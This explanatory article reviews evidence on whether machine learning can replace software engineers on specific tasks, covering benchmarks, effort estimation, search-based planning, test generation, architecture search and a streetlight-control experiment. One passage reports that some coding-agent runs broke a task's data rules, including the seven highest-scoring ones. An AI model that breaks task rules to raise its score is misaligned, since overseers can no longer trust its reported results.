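# Can machine learning replace software engineers on particular tasks? The evidence, and how to decide what to automate

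## What it means for a machine to match an engineer on a task

Software engineering is the work of specifying, designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. In machine learning, a computer develops its behaviour from data or repeated trial, without a person writing out each rule. Researchers have long used machine learning to automate parts of software engineering, but they seldom checked whether a competent engineer would have done better. *Software Engineers vs. Machine Learning Algorithms* (Nascimento, Lucena and colleagues, 2018) appears to report the first direct comparison, on the control of streetlights, and many others have followed. The results are easy to misread because "replace" and "performance" each have more than one meaning, and because the conditions of a comparison can determine which side does better.

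### Tasks and jobs, replacement and assistance

A task is a piece of engineering work with an identifiable output, such as a control rule, a bug fix or a suite of tests. A job is made up of many tasks, and plenty of them involve no code. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, part of a US government database of occupations, lists conferring with analysts and programmers about system design and supervising other technical staff. The longer list in *Software Developers* includes checking whether a design is feasible within time and cost limits and consulting customers about project progress.

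Suppose a shop's website charges too much tax on discounted goods. A machine that corrects the calculation has completed one task, but the engineer's job also includes asking the accounts department what the rule should be and deciding whether the fix can wait until Monday.

A machine replaces an engineer on a task when it does the task itself, even if someone checks the result. For example, a program might rewrite a tax calculation by itself, with an engineer only reading and approving the new version. A machine assists an engineer when she does the task with its help, as when she writes a correction while her editor suggests the next few lines for her to accept or reject. Evidence about replacement is weak evidence about assistance, and vice versa, because a trial of assisted engineers measures how engineer and machine perform together, while a contest between engineers and an unaided machine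 measures them separately.

When a machine replaces an engineer on a task, the team must also spend time and money checking whether its solution is acceptable. If an engineer could write the tax fix in forty minutes but needs an hour to confirm that the machine's version is right, the team loses twenty minutes.

### The machines

Four kinds of system appear in these comparisons, and they produce different things.

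A learned controller is the part of a device's software that turns sensor readings into actions using rules found by training. In the streetlight study, the controller was a small neural network, which uses adjustable numbers to compute outputs from inputs. The researchers set those numbers by neuroevolution, in which software generates many candidate networks, scores each one in a simulation, keeps and varies the best, and repeats.

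AutoML (automated machine learning) is software that chooses and tunes a machine-learning model in place of a specialist. It trains a model with one configuration, measures it on data kept out of training, and uses the score to pick the next configuration. Its output is a trained model, and the human it should be compared with is a machine-learning specialist.

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text, including source code, to predict what comes next. It writes a program one fragment at a time, predicting each from the request and what it has already written. Earlier code generators needed detailed formal specifications (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025, *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*), but a language model can start from an ordinary sentence. On its own, the model does not run the code it writes.

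A coding agent can run its own code, get an error message and try again. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines an agent as a language model inside a harness, which is the program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues. At each step, the model receives the record of everything so far and produces a response, often a command to open a file or run a test. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the record, and the cycle repeats. An agent's result therefore reflects both its model and its harness. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka moved three agents to a larger model, one gained more than twice as much as the others.

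### Tests, code review and pull requests

Engineers have two main ways of finding out whether code is good. The first is the test, a short program that runs other code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A test of the shop's code might enter an item reduced from 100 dollars to 80, with 10 per cent tax, and check that the total is 88. Tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

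The second is code review, in which another engineer reads the change before it takes effect. Many projects do this through pull requests, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as proposals to merge code changes into a project. A contributor opens the request, and colleagues discuss it line by line. Automated checks also run, and GitHub lists tests, builds and code scans among them. The contributor revises the change, and then a maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, merges or rejects it.

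Researchers have scored systems both on whether their code passes tests and on whether maintainers would merge it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench, one of the best known, consists of real issues from software repositories, with tests that decide whether each proposed change passes (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). A maintainer's decision to merge is a stricter standard, since maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test.

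### What makes one program better than another

A quality criterion is any property by which people judge a solution. The usual reference list is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose 2023 edition appears in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). It divides software product quality into nine characteristics. The first is functional suitability, or whether the program does what its users need. The others are security, safety, reliability, maintainability, flexibility, performance efficiency (how sparingly the program uses time and resources), compatibility with other products, and interaction capability (roughly, usability). Each has subdivisions, and most tests measure functional correctness, a subdivision of functional suitability. Five criteria matter most for comparing engineers with machines.

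| Quality criterion | Meaning in ISO/IEC 25010 | A common way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The program gives accurate results | Share of tests it passes |
| Performance efficiency | It keeps within limits on time and on resources, energy included | Running time, memory or energy against a reference solution |
| Security | It protects data and withstands attack | Simulated attacks; searches for known weaknesses |
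| Maintainability | Its maintainers can change it effectively and efficiently | Complexity scores, analysis tools, reviewers' opinions |
| Flexibility | People can adapt it to new requirements, uses or surroundings | A trial in a setting its designer never saw |

The experiments define flexibility more narrowly than the standard does, as how well an unchanged solution works in a setting it was not built for. Nascimento and colleagues called this "reuse" in 2018. The standard uses "reusability" for a different quality, a part of maintainability that concerns using one product to build several systems.

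One program can easily be better than another on one criterion and worse on a second. Suppose two programs find duplicates in a list of 10,000 email addresses. Program A compares every address with every later one, making just under 50 million comparisons. Program B goes through the list once, checking whether each address is already in a lookup table and adding it if not, which takes 10,000 lookups. Both find the same duplicates, so they are equally correct. B is far faster, but its table takes up memory that A does not need. B is the obvious choice on an office server, but it may not run at all on a sensor with a few kilobytes of memory.

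The gap can be much wider with security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks around 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six leading coding agents. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security, and hidden tests checked both function and security. The agents produced working code on 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1 per cent. In one example from the paper, a document importer handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside its folder, a flaw no ordinary user would notice. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases in places where human programmers had already gone wrong, so the figures need some care. No engineers attempted the same tasks, so the results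 don't show whether people would have done better.

Most studies nonetheless report a single criterion. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving machine-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one the technique was meant to improve. Researchers also do not always focus on the qualities engineers value most. In the literature that Sun and colleagues surveyed, security accounted for 33.6 per cent of the work and maintainability for 17.2 per cent, but the practitioners in their workshops put maintainability and readability first.

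"Performance" is the word most likely to mislead. In the 2018 streetlight study, it means the overall outcome score, which combines how many people finished their walk, how long they took and how much energy the lamps used. *Comparing Software Developers with ChatGPT* (Nascimento, Alencar and Cowan, 2023), a later study of contest programmers, uses it for running speed in milliseconds and scores memory separately. A statement that machines "outperform novices" would therefore mean different things in the two papers, even though they share three authors. It is safer to keep "performance" for how well a solution does its work in the setting it was built for, and to write "running speed" when a study measured that.

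High performance in this sense also does not guarantee flexibility. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts late departures of US flights. When the researchers tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained.

### The conditions of a fair comparison

The engineer and the machine need the same task and the same information. This is hard to arrange because a language model may have seen the problem, or its answer, during training; Nascimento and colleagues could not rule this out for ChatGPT even with recent contest problems. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that differences in how people and machines receive a task can make the observed result a poor guide to underlying competence, a related point that *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) takes up. Both must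 also follow the same rules. Among 312 of the flight-delay runs, ten delivered programs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so an engineer who kept to the rules would have lost to them.

It is just as important that the machine and the engineer have equal chances to test and revise their work. A programmer who can run her code and fix its failures will beat an equally able one who must submit a first draft. The 2018 streetlight experiment favored the network, which evolved through repeated trials in a simulator, while the engineers filled in pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. Human contestants can have the advantage when they may resubmit but a language model gets only one attempt.

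Whether a machine matches a human also depends on which human. It may match a novice but not a working professional, a specialist in the problem or the best person in the world. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the machine's. These details are relevant in other fields too, but few researchers report them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for systems that interpret images and found a human baseline in 49, only one of which stated a time limit. The participants' effort matters too. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends training them properly and paying them better, given how much work goes into improving the systems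 they are compared with.

The machine must also be tested more than once, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six pairings of model and harness on the 500 tasks of a human-screened version of SWE-bench. They ran each pairing ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The score of an identical configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, so a published improvement of two or three points may be luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found similar variation on their single task, where comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

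Repeated runs allow three different scores. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The second, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* do. For a task with *c* successes in *m* runs,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

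where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. If an agent solves a task in three runs out of ten, pass@1 is 30 per cent, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53 per cent, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7 per cent. Real agents spread out in the same way. One that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five and 15.5 per cent all five times. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that goes beyond fixing reported issues, scores fell by a factor of two to three between succeeding at least once in three trials and succeeding every time.

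An employer should choose between these scores based on how hard it is to check the agent's work. A team with trustworthy tests that are easy to run can let the agent try five times and keep whatever passes, so pass@k is close to the success rate it will see. A team that cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one needs an agent that is right every time. Engineers vary too, so comparing an agent with one engineer on one afternoon has the same weakness as relying on a single run of the agent.

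Finally, the score should measure what matters in use. ISO/IEC 25010 lists nine quality characteristics without a fixed ranking, and their priority depends on who will use the system, for what purpose and in what surroundings. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers choose suitable baselines and metrics and check a model's output against human judgement. A town buying streetlight software cares about dark pavements and the electricity bill, and probably about whether the same rules will work in the next district. Differences of milliseconds in the program's decision time matter little to the town, as long as the lamps come on before pedestrians reach them.

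## Experts against algorithms before 2018

People were asking which parts of software engineering a machine could take over decades before anyone tested an engineer and a learning system on the same programming task. In *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent* (1986), Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, asked how much of the work people could hand to the system, how much they still had to do themselves, and how the two could communicate. He divided the work according to what compilers could do. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, so it needs an exact program to start from. "Charge the right tax on sale items" is not exact, because somebody still has to decide whether the tax applies to the full price or the reduced one. Simon held that human beings, unlike compilers, could turn loose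 situations into formal problems. He expected software engineers either to join forces with AI researchers or to end up reinventing AI.

Ian Sommerville, a software engineering researcher, reviewed the uses of AI in his field in 1993. He expected it to support work on problems whose solutions are "neither right nor wrong" (quoted by Nascimento and colleagues) but suit a situation better or worse, such as requirements analysis and project management.

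Without a direct comparison, even a firm's own engineers could misjudge whether they or an algorithm would do better. Nascimento and colleagues mention a Brazilian company that bought software to select petroleum exploration models. Its engineers decided they could do better by hand, but when the manual and automatic solutions were compared, the automatic one was better.

### Estimating how long a project will take

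Project management supplied the first long run of comparisons. Before a software project starts, somebody has to forecast how much work it will take, and the forecasts were poor. Projects used 30 to 40 per cent more effort than their estimates on average, according to a survey cited by Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*. Researchers had been building formal models to improve on this since at least the 1960s. Many took the form

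$$\text{effort} = a \times \text{size}^{\,b} \times \text{adjustment},$$

where *a* and *b* come from past projects and the adjustment reflects things like the team's skill and the difficulty of the product. Suppose a firm measures size in thousands of lines of code and uses *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.1. A program of 10,000 lines then comes to about 38 person-months, and a 20 per cent surcharge for a development method new to the team raises this to about 45. Other models found the most similar finished projects and adjusted their figures, which is a simple form of learning from data.

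A project leader often did much the same from memory, and could seldom explain how they reached the final number. Most organisations preferred the project leader. *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) cites a survey at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which 83 per cent of estimators relied mainly on informal comparison with earlier work and only 7 per cent on models.

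Jørgensen found fifteen studies that compared experts with models. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference. Much of this split reflects whether the experts or the models could use local knowledge. In four experiments the models had not been fitted to the organisation whose projects they were estimating, and the experts won all four. In one of these, fourteen project leaders beat two commercial tools on a single finished project. In four other studies the researchers had fitted the models to local data, and the models tied or won. But three of those four used students, and the fourth gave professionals project information in an unfamiliar format.

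Studies of real projects had different problems. In one, covering 140 changes to an industrial system, a model based on similar tasks beat the engineers' original estimates. But the model learned from every other task in the set, including later ones that the engineers couldn't have known about when they made their estimates. The engineers had an advantage too, because their estimates could influence the work. A programmer who has promised to finish in forty hours may cut a feature to do so, which makes the estimate look accurate.

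By 2007 Jørgensen had collected sixteen studies comparing experts' estimates of software effort with those of models, and the experts' average accuracy was higher in ten of them. This was unusual. The psychologist Paul Meehl had shown in 1954 that statistical formulas usually predicted as well as clinicians or better, and by 1986 he could cite about ninety studies, of which barely half a dozen even weakly favoured the clinician. Jørgensen's explanation is that diseases have fairly stable biological causes, whereas software tools and production methods keep changing, and so does the relation between a program's size and the work it takes. A project leader may also know something that standard models don't include, such as that one of her developers solved almost the same problem last year.

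Extra knowledge did not always help experts, since irrelevant information could badly distort their estimates. In a study of 54 maintainers, a simple statistical model predicted unexpected maintenance problems better than people with long experience. Four of the sixteen studies in the 2007 review tried combining judgement with a model, and the combinations were about as accurate as the best single method. Jørgensen and Boehm argued opposite sides of the question in a published debate, *Software Development Effort Estimation*, although both were inclined to combine judgement with models. Mair and Shepperd, who studied professionals making predictions with and without software tools, urged particular care in *Human vs. Algorithm* over how people and algorithms interact on problems that are rare and valuable. Project estimates often fit that description, since a firm may start only a few large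 projects a year and wait many months to learn whether a forecast was right, which leaves few results for improving either the model or the expert's judgement.

### Planning releases by search

Algorithms did far better when a computer could score an answer immediately. *Search Based Software Engineering*, by Harman, McMinn and colleagues, describes a research programme that aimed to have machines, rather than people, search for solutions to engineering problems. An engineer defines what counts as a candidate solution and supplies a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. The algorithm then generates candidates and uses their scores to decide what to try next.

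A favourite problem was choosing which features to put in the next release of a product. If feature *i* has value $v_i$ and cost $c_i$, and the budget is *B*, the task is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the release includes the feature and 0 if it does not. Suppose the budget is ten days. Feature A takes six days and is worth 9 points, B takes five and is worth 7, and C takes five and is worth 6. A planner who starts with the best value per day picks A, has too little time left for anything else and ends with 9 points. B and C together fill the ten days exactly and give 13. With three features anybody can see this, but 35 features allow about 34 billion combinations.

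Jerffeson Souza and colleagues collected studies comparing people with search algorithms in a chapter of Colanzi and McMinn's *Search-Based Software Engineering* (2018). The earliest, by Baker and colleagues in 2006, used data from a large telecommunications company. Experts had ranked 40 components for a product. The researchers set aside five essential ones and compared selections from the other 35. Under a tight budget, a greedy algorithm, which adds whichever component looks best at each step, scored about 136 per cent higher than the experts' selection. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse selection to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one, scored 158 per cent higher. The researchers attributed the gap to the algorithms' ability to fit in many more features.

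The broadest contest came in 2010, when Souza and other colleagues published *The Human Competitiveness of Search Based Software Engineering*. They compared four search algorithms with 63 practitioners on four problems in planning and test selection, using two instances of each problem. They judged the algorithms by one of eight criteria that the computer scientist John Koza and colleagues had proposed for calling a result "human-competitive". This criterion requires a result to hold its own or win in a regulated contest with human contestants. The algorithms met it with very little computing effort.

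In a 2011 study, Freitas, Coutinho and Souza added dependencies between features, so that choosing one might require another, and used an exact method guaranteed to find the best plan. Plans made by 21 people for one artificial problem were on average 40.74 per cent worse than the best plan, and those made by 13 people for another were 18.90 per cent worse. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies good plans over many generations, came within about 2 per cent of the best plan on both problems.

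These conditions were close to ideal for a machine, because every feature's value and required effort were known in advance and the highest score won. In a real firm, the effort figures are estimates, with the weaknesses described above. If feature B turns out to take six days, the 13-point plan no longer fits the budget. The values are somebody's judgement of what customers want, so a planner who doubts them may be right to reject the top-scoring plan.

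Release planning is also the sort of problem Sommerville had in mind, with answers that are more or less appropriate. But the algorithms could start only after people had decided how to measure appropriateness as a number, the step Simon had assigned to humans.

Search could still discover things that experts had missed. Formulas for locating faults rank the parts of a program by how suspicious they are, based on which tests passed and which failed. An evolutionary search had produced thirty such formulas, and in 2013 Xie and colleagues proved that four of them were optimal for programs with a single fault. One of the four was equivalent to a formula people had already found, and the other three were new.

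Direct contests between people and algorithms remained rare. Souza and colleagues looked through 90 works that either cited the 2010 paper or were cited by it. They kept 29 that discussed competing with humans, and only seven of those had tested it. The chapter in Colanzi and McMinn concludes that the machine outperformed people in all seven, but the results of one, an experiment on software testing, are more complicated than that.

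### Tests that covered more code and found no more faults

Fraser, Staats and colleagues, in *Does Automated White-Box Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2013), studied EvoSuite, a tool that writes tests for Java programs. EvoSuite evolves sets of tests to increase branch coverage, the share of a program's branches (such as the two outcomes of an "if") that the tests execute. It has no description of what the program should do, so it bases each test's expected result on what the program does now. If the shop's faulty code charges 90 dollars for the sale item that should cost 88, EvoSuite writes a test that expects 90, and the faulty code passes. A person has to notice the error and correct the test.

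The researchers gave 49 people an hour to test one of three small pieces of Java code, each with five planted faults. Some wrote their tests by hand, while others began with tests generated by EvoSuite and could correct, delete or add to them, so the trial compared unaided people with people assisted by the tool. Five participants worked in industry. The rest came from a university computer science department, and most of them were undergraduates.

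The tool raised branch coverage, as it was designed to. On Option, a piece of code that handles a command-line setting, median coverage rose by 300 per cent. Everyone who used the tool there reached at least 80 per cent, while nobody without it reached 36 per cent. However, people using the tool did not find more faults in any of the three pieces of code.

| Code under test | Planted faults found (tool / by hand) | Wrong tests left in (tool / by hand) | Later faults caught (tool / by hand) |
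|---|---|---|---|
| Option | 0.38 / 0.89 | 8.5 / 1.22 | 51% / 38% |
| Rational | 2.12 / 2.33 | 5.14 / 2.8 | 61% / 73% |
| DocType | 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 0.75 | 47% / 57% |

The figures are averages per participant. A wrong test is one that fails on correct code. The last column shows how many small, deliberate errors the finished tests would catch. The tool improved this number on Option but not on the other two.

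Fraser and colleagues calculated that EvoSuite's initial tests could have exposed about three of the five faults in each piece of code if the participants had corrected every wrong expectation, but they did not manage to. On Rational, which handles fractions, participants spent roughly three minutes per generated test working out what it did before they began their main testing. Among people using the tool, those who wrote more tests of their own tended to find more faults (a correlation of 0.72), while those who kept more of the generated tests tended to find fewer (−0.50). Participants no longer had to invent inputs, but they still had to decide what the right answer was, now for tests they had not written.

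For DocType, which handles the heading of an XML document, a configuration mistake stopped EvoSuite from loading one component. As a result, it produced many tests that expected a meaningless error message, and its coverage was poor. None of the participants noted the problem. The researchers kept the data as an example of what happens when a tool gives bad output.

None of the differences in faults found was statistically significant, but with only six to nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Fraser, Staats, McMinn and colleagues returned to the question in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2015). In two experiments with 97 people in total, the tool again did not help people find more faults. Coverage had been an attractive target because a computer can count branches in seconds, but it cannot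 count the undiscovered faults that the testers were looking for.

### Neural networks that design neural networks

Machine-learning researchers soon applied automatic search to part of their own job. Designing a neural network means choosing its architecture: how many layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. Specialists had done this by experience and trial. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google handed the choice to a second neural network, called the controller. The search worked as follows:

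1. The controller proposes a design as a series of choices, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer and which earlier layers feed into it.
2. The software builds the proposed network and trains it on labelled examples.
3. It measures the trained network's accuracy on examples held back from training. The controller's reward depends on this accuracy.
4. It adjusts the controller to make the choices behind good designs more likely, and the cycle begins again.

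The adjustment follows a standard rule of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. For a batch of *m* designs, it moves the controller's internal numbers θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (R_k - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(d_k;\theta),$$

where $P(d_k;\theta)$ is the probability that the controller proposes design $d_k$, $R_k$ is that design's reward and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. The gradient symbol ∇ stands for the change in θ that would raise the probability fastest. A design that beats the recent average therefore becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

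Zoph and Le's controller tried 12,800 designs for recognising objects in small photographs, using 800 graphics processors. The best network, after further tuning, made errors on 3.65 per cent of the test photographs. The best comparable network designed by people, a version of DenseNet, made errors on 3.74 per cent, a difference of nine photographs in a test set of 10,000. Another version of DenseNet had an error rate of 3.46 per cent, but it used a type of layer that the controller was not allowed to use. The controller did better on a language task, measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Its design scored 62.4 against a previous best of 66.0 (lower is better).

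No specialist competed under the same conditions. The comparison was with published networks, which many people had developed over years. That is a demanding standard, but it is weak evidence of what one engineer could have done with 800 processors. It was also unclear how much the controller's learning contributed. Zoph and Le had found that the controller beat random choice on the language task, but later evidence was less favourable to elaborate search methods. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the options used by DARTS, a leading method of the time. To save computing, they let the candidate networks share trained parameters, as DARTS did. Random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the same language task, against 55.7 for DARTS, and an error rate of 2.85 per cent on the photographs,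 against 2.76.

In these studies, a human specialist drew up the options and ruled out most of the bad designs before the search began. If random picks from those options do almost as well as a sophisticated search, much of the credit belongs to the specialist.

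## The 2018 streetlight experiment

In the studies of automated network design, no specialist worked on the same problem under the same conditions as the machine. The IEEE conference paper *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Collaboration between Software Engineers and Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes a more direct comparison. Nascimento and colleagues asked 14 software engineers to solve a streetlight control problem that a learning algorithm had already solved, then scored every solution in the same simulator. Three engineers beat the learned solution in the neighbourhood where it had evolved. When the researchers moved all the solutions, unchanged, to a second neighbourhood, the learned one still worked, but 13 of the 14 human ones did not.

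### Streetlights that make their own decisions

The problem was to write the rules by which streetlights switch themselves on and off. They should use little energy without leaving pedestrians in the dark, and no central computer directs them. Once a second, each streetlight reads four inputs:

- the brightness around it (dark, dim or light)
- whether its motion sensor detects a person
- the radio signal from the closest streetlight (0, 0.5 or 1)
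- whether it decided, a second earlier, to listen for signals

It then sets three outputs: the lamp's brightness (off, dim or on), the radio signal (0, 0.5 or 1), and whether to listen for signals during the next second. The signals have no fixed meaning, so each designer can choose what they stand for, such as 1 for "somebody is coming" or 0.5 for "the bulb has failed".

The simulated neighbourhood has 18 streetlights and 34 stretches of path between them. Three bulbs fail during the simulation. A walker can move only if both their current position and the next one have some light, and they move slowly where the light is partial. Lighting a lamp only when somebody is beneath it therefore fails at night, because the next lamp stays off and the walker can't move on. A good rule has to send a radio signal to the next lamp or keep it dimly lit in advance.

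Every solution received a score from the same formula:

$$\text{score} = 1.0\,P - 0.6\,T - 0.4\,E$$

*P* is the percentage of walkers who arrive before the simulation ends. *T* is the time they spend walking, as a percentage of one and a half times the length of the simulation. *E* is the energy the streetlights use, radio included, as a percentage of the most they could use. The contest had a single walker, so *P* was either 0 or 100 in each run. The researchers ran every solution at night, in the late afternoon and in the morning, and averaged the three scores. Weighting the periods by their length in hours made very little difference.

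### What each side had to work with

Nascimento and Lucena (2018) had already built the learned controller in *Engineering Cooperative Smart Things based on Embodied Cognition*. It is a neural network with four inputs, two intermediate units, three outputs and 14 adjustable numbers that control its behavior. They used neuroevolution to set those numbers in the simulator. Nascimento, Alencar and Cowan (2023) report in *GPT-in-the-Loop* that the search ran for 200 generations, each with 50 interactions with the simulated environment. During training, ten walkers started at random points and a fifth of the bulbs failed.

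The evolved networks used the radio only when it was worth the energy. In an early version without broken bulbs, the best networks turned listening off. Once bulbs began to fail, networks that communicated scored better, and a simple code emerged in which a streetlight with a broken bulb sends 0.5 and a neighbour that receives the signal lights up. Nobody had specified this code. Because they could not read it directly from the network, Nascimento and Lucena recorded the network's inputs and outputs and worked out the rules from the logs.

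The engineers were graduate students at two Brazilian universities, each with at least two years' experience of software development. Eight had built at least one application for the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects fitted with sensors and network connections, and six had not. The engineers filled in a pseudocode form that listed every combination of inputs, choosing the three outputs for each. The four inputs have 36 combinations, but only 24 can occur because a streetlight that is not listening receives nothing. Each of the 24 has 18 possible sets of outputs, so the form allows about 10³⁰ different controllers. The researchers translated the completed forms into Java and ran them.

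The engineers' example covered less of the problem than the network's training did. It had one walker, who had to get from point 0 to point 11 within 12 seconds, while the network had evolved with ten walkers on varied routes. However, the instructions warned the engineers that their rules might be used in other places and so should not depend on how the lamps were numbered.

The published procedure also includes no step for the engineers to run their rules and revise them. Most of them gave their own solution the highest confidence rating, which Nascimento and colleagues took as a reason to trust the results. But six of the 14 solutions failed in the neighbourhood the engineers had been shown, so the high ratings may instead show how hard it was to judge the rules without running them.

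### Scores in the first neighbourhood

The table ranks all 14 engineers, the learned network, and a controller that leaves every lamp off. A solution "works" if the walker reaches the destination at night.

| Solution | Internet of Things experience | Average score, first neighbourhood | Works there | Works in the second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 3 | High | 62.88 | Yes | No |
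| Engineer 4 | Low | 62.49 | Yes | No |
| Engineer 10 | None | 61.60 | Yes | No |
| Learned network | – | 59.53 | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer 14 | Low | 56.91 | Yes | No |
| Engineer 1 | High | 55.48 | Yes | No |
| Engineer 7 | Medium | 54.37 | Yes | No |
| Engineer 6 | Low | 51.09 | Yes | No |
| Engineer 12 | Medium | 47.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer 5 | None | 30.50 | No | No |
| Engineer 13 | None | 30.32 | No | No |
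| Engineer 11 | None | 29.67 | No | No |
| Engineer 9 | High | 28.62 | No | No |
| All lamps off | – | 28.33 | No | No |
| Engineer 2 | None | 26.99 | No | No |
| Engineer 8 | None | 16.59 | No | No |

Rules that fail at night still score points because walkers don't need lamps in daylight. Leaving every lamp off scores 28.33, and five of the six failed solutions score within three points of that.

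Engineer 3 beat the network by getting the walker home faster, but used more energy. Averaged over the three periods, the trip figure was 55.55 for engineer 3 and 62.03 for the network, and energy use was 9.46 for engineer 3 and 8.10 for the network. The network's rules probably explain the difference. In the examples that Nascimento and Lucena printed, a lamp responds to a person or a signal by going to half brightness, which saves energy but slows people down.

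The engineers' rules were more wasteful by day. Only the network and the rules from engineers 5 and 11 used no energy in full daylight, and those two engineers' rules didn't work at night. All the rules that did work at night also used energy in full daylight, when nobody needed a lamp.

Experience mattered a good deal. Seven of the eight engineers with Internet of Things experience produced working rules, against one of the six without. If experience made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the experienced group would occur about 1.6 per cent of the time. But the amount of experience predicted an engineer's performance poorly. The three engineers who rated their experience as high finished first, sixth and thirteenth among the 16 entries, and engineer 10, who had none, beat the network.

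Some of the six failures might have been avoided if the engineers could have used the simulator. In 2023 Nascimento and colleagues gave the engineers' problem description to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Its first set of rules scored 29.49, about the same as the engineers' failed sets. The researchers then added the simulator's energy and trip figures to the request. GPT-4's second set, which kept lamps half lit whenever it was dark, scored 61.20, and its third scored 62.44, just behind the best engineer. People may not respond to feedback as GPT-4 did, but the engineers were scored on their first drafts, and GPT-4's second draft scored more than 30 points higher than its first.

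### What the two t-tests support

Nascimento and colleagues also compared the network with the engineers as groups. They used a one-sample t-test, which measures how far a group's average lies from a fixed number, relative to the uncertainty in that average:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - 59.53}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the group's average score, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores (how widely they spread) and *n* is the number of engineers. The more negative *t* is, the harder it is to explain the group's shortfall by chance. The researchers chose a strict threshold, which chance alone would cross one time in a hundred.

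| Group | Engineers | Average | Standard deviation | *t* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With experience | 8 | 52.46 | 10.91 | −1.83 | −3.00 |
| Without experience | 6 | 32.61 | 15.15 | −4.35 | −3.37 |

The inexperienced group crossed the threshold, so Nascimento and colleagues concluded that machine learning did better than engineers without experience. The researchers drew no such conclusion about the experienced group, which did not cross it. They call this group "IoT expert software engineers", although three of the eight described their experience as low.

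The researchers then went further and wrote that, on performance alone, they had evidence that "software engineers can perform SE tasks better than machine learning". Three engineers did outperform the network, but the t-test does not support the same claim about experienced engineers in general. Their average was seven points below the network's, and six of them scored below it individually.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially with only eight people. The difference would have been statistically significant only if the experienced group had averaged below about 48, more than 11 points worse than the network. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's average runs from 43.3 to 61.6, so the scores are compatible with a true average anywhere from 16 points below the network's to two points above it. The result would also have narrowly missed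 the more common 5 per cent threshold, with a p-value of about 5.5 per cent.

Both tests also treat 59.53 as a known constant, when it is the score of one network from one evolutionary search. Arcuri and Briand warn in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* that randomized algorithms like this search give different results each time they run on the same problem. *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* reviewed software engineering research from 2009 and 2010 and found that studies tended not to account properly for this randomness.

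Later results suggest that 59.53 was not a fluke. Nascimento (2019), in *Self-Configurable IoT Embedded Agents controlled by Neural Networks*, trained new streetlight networks in a similar simulation. A single network for all conditions averaged about 59.39, and a system that switched networks by time of day averaged about 60.31. However, these networks were larger than the 2018 one, and two averages give little evidence of how much results would vary between repeated searches.

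Both conclusions could withstand some variation in the network's score. The result for inexperienced engineers would hold at the 1 per cent threshold as long as the network's typical score was above about 53.5, so it is fairly secure for these six people. The test would have shown experienced engineers to be worse than the network only if its typical score had exceeded about 64, and an ordinary amount of luck in the search would not have changed the actual result for them.

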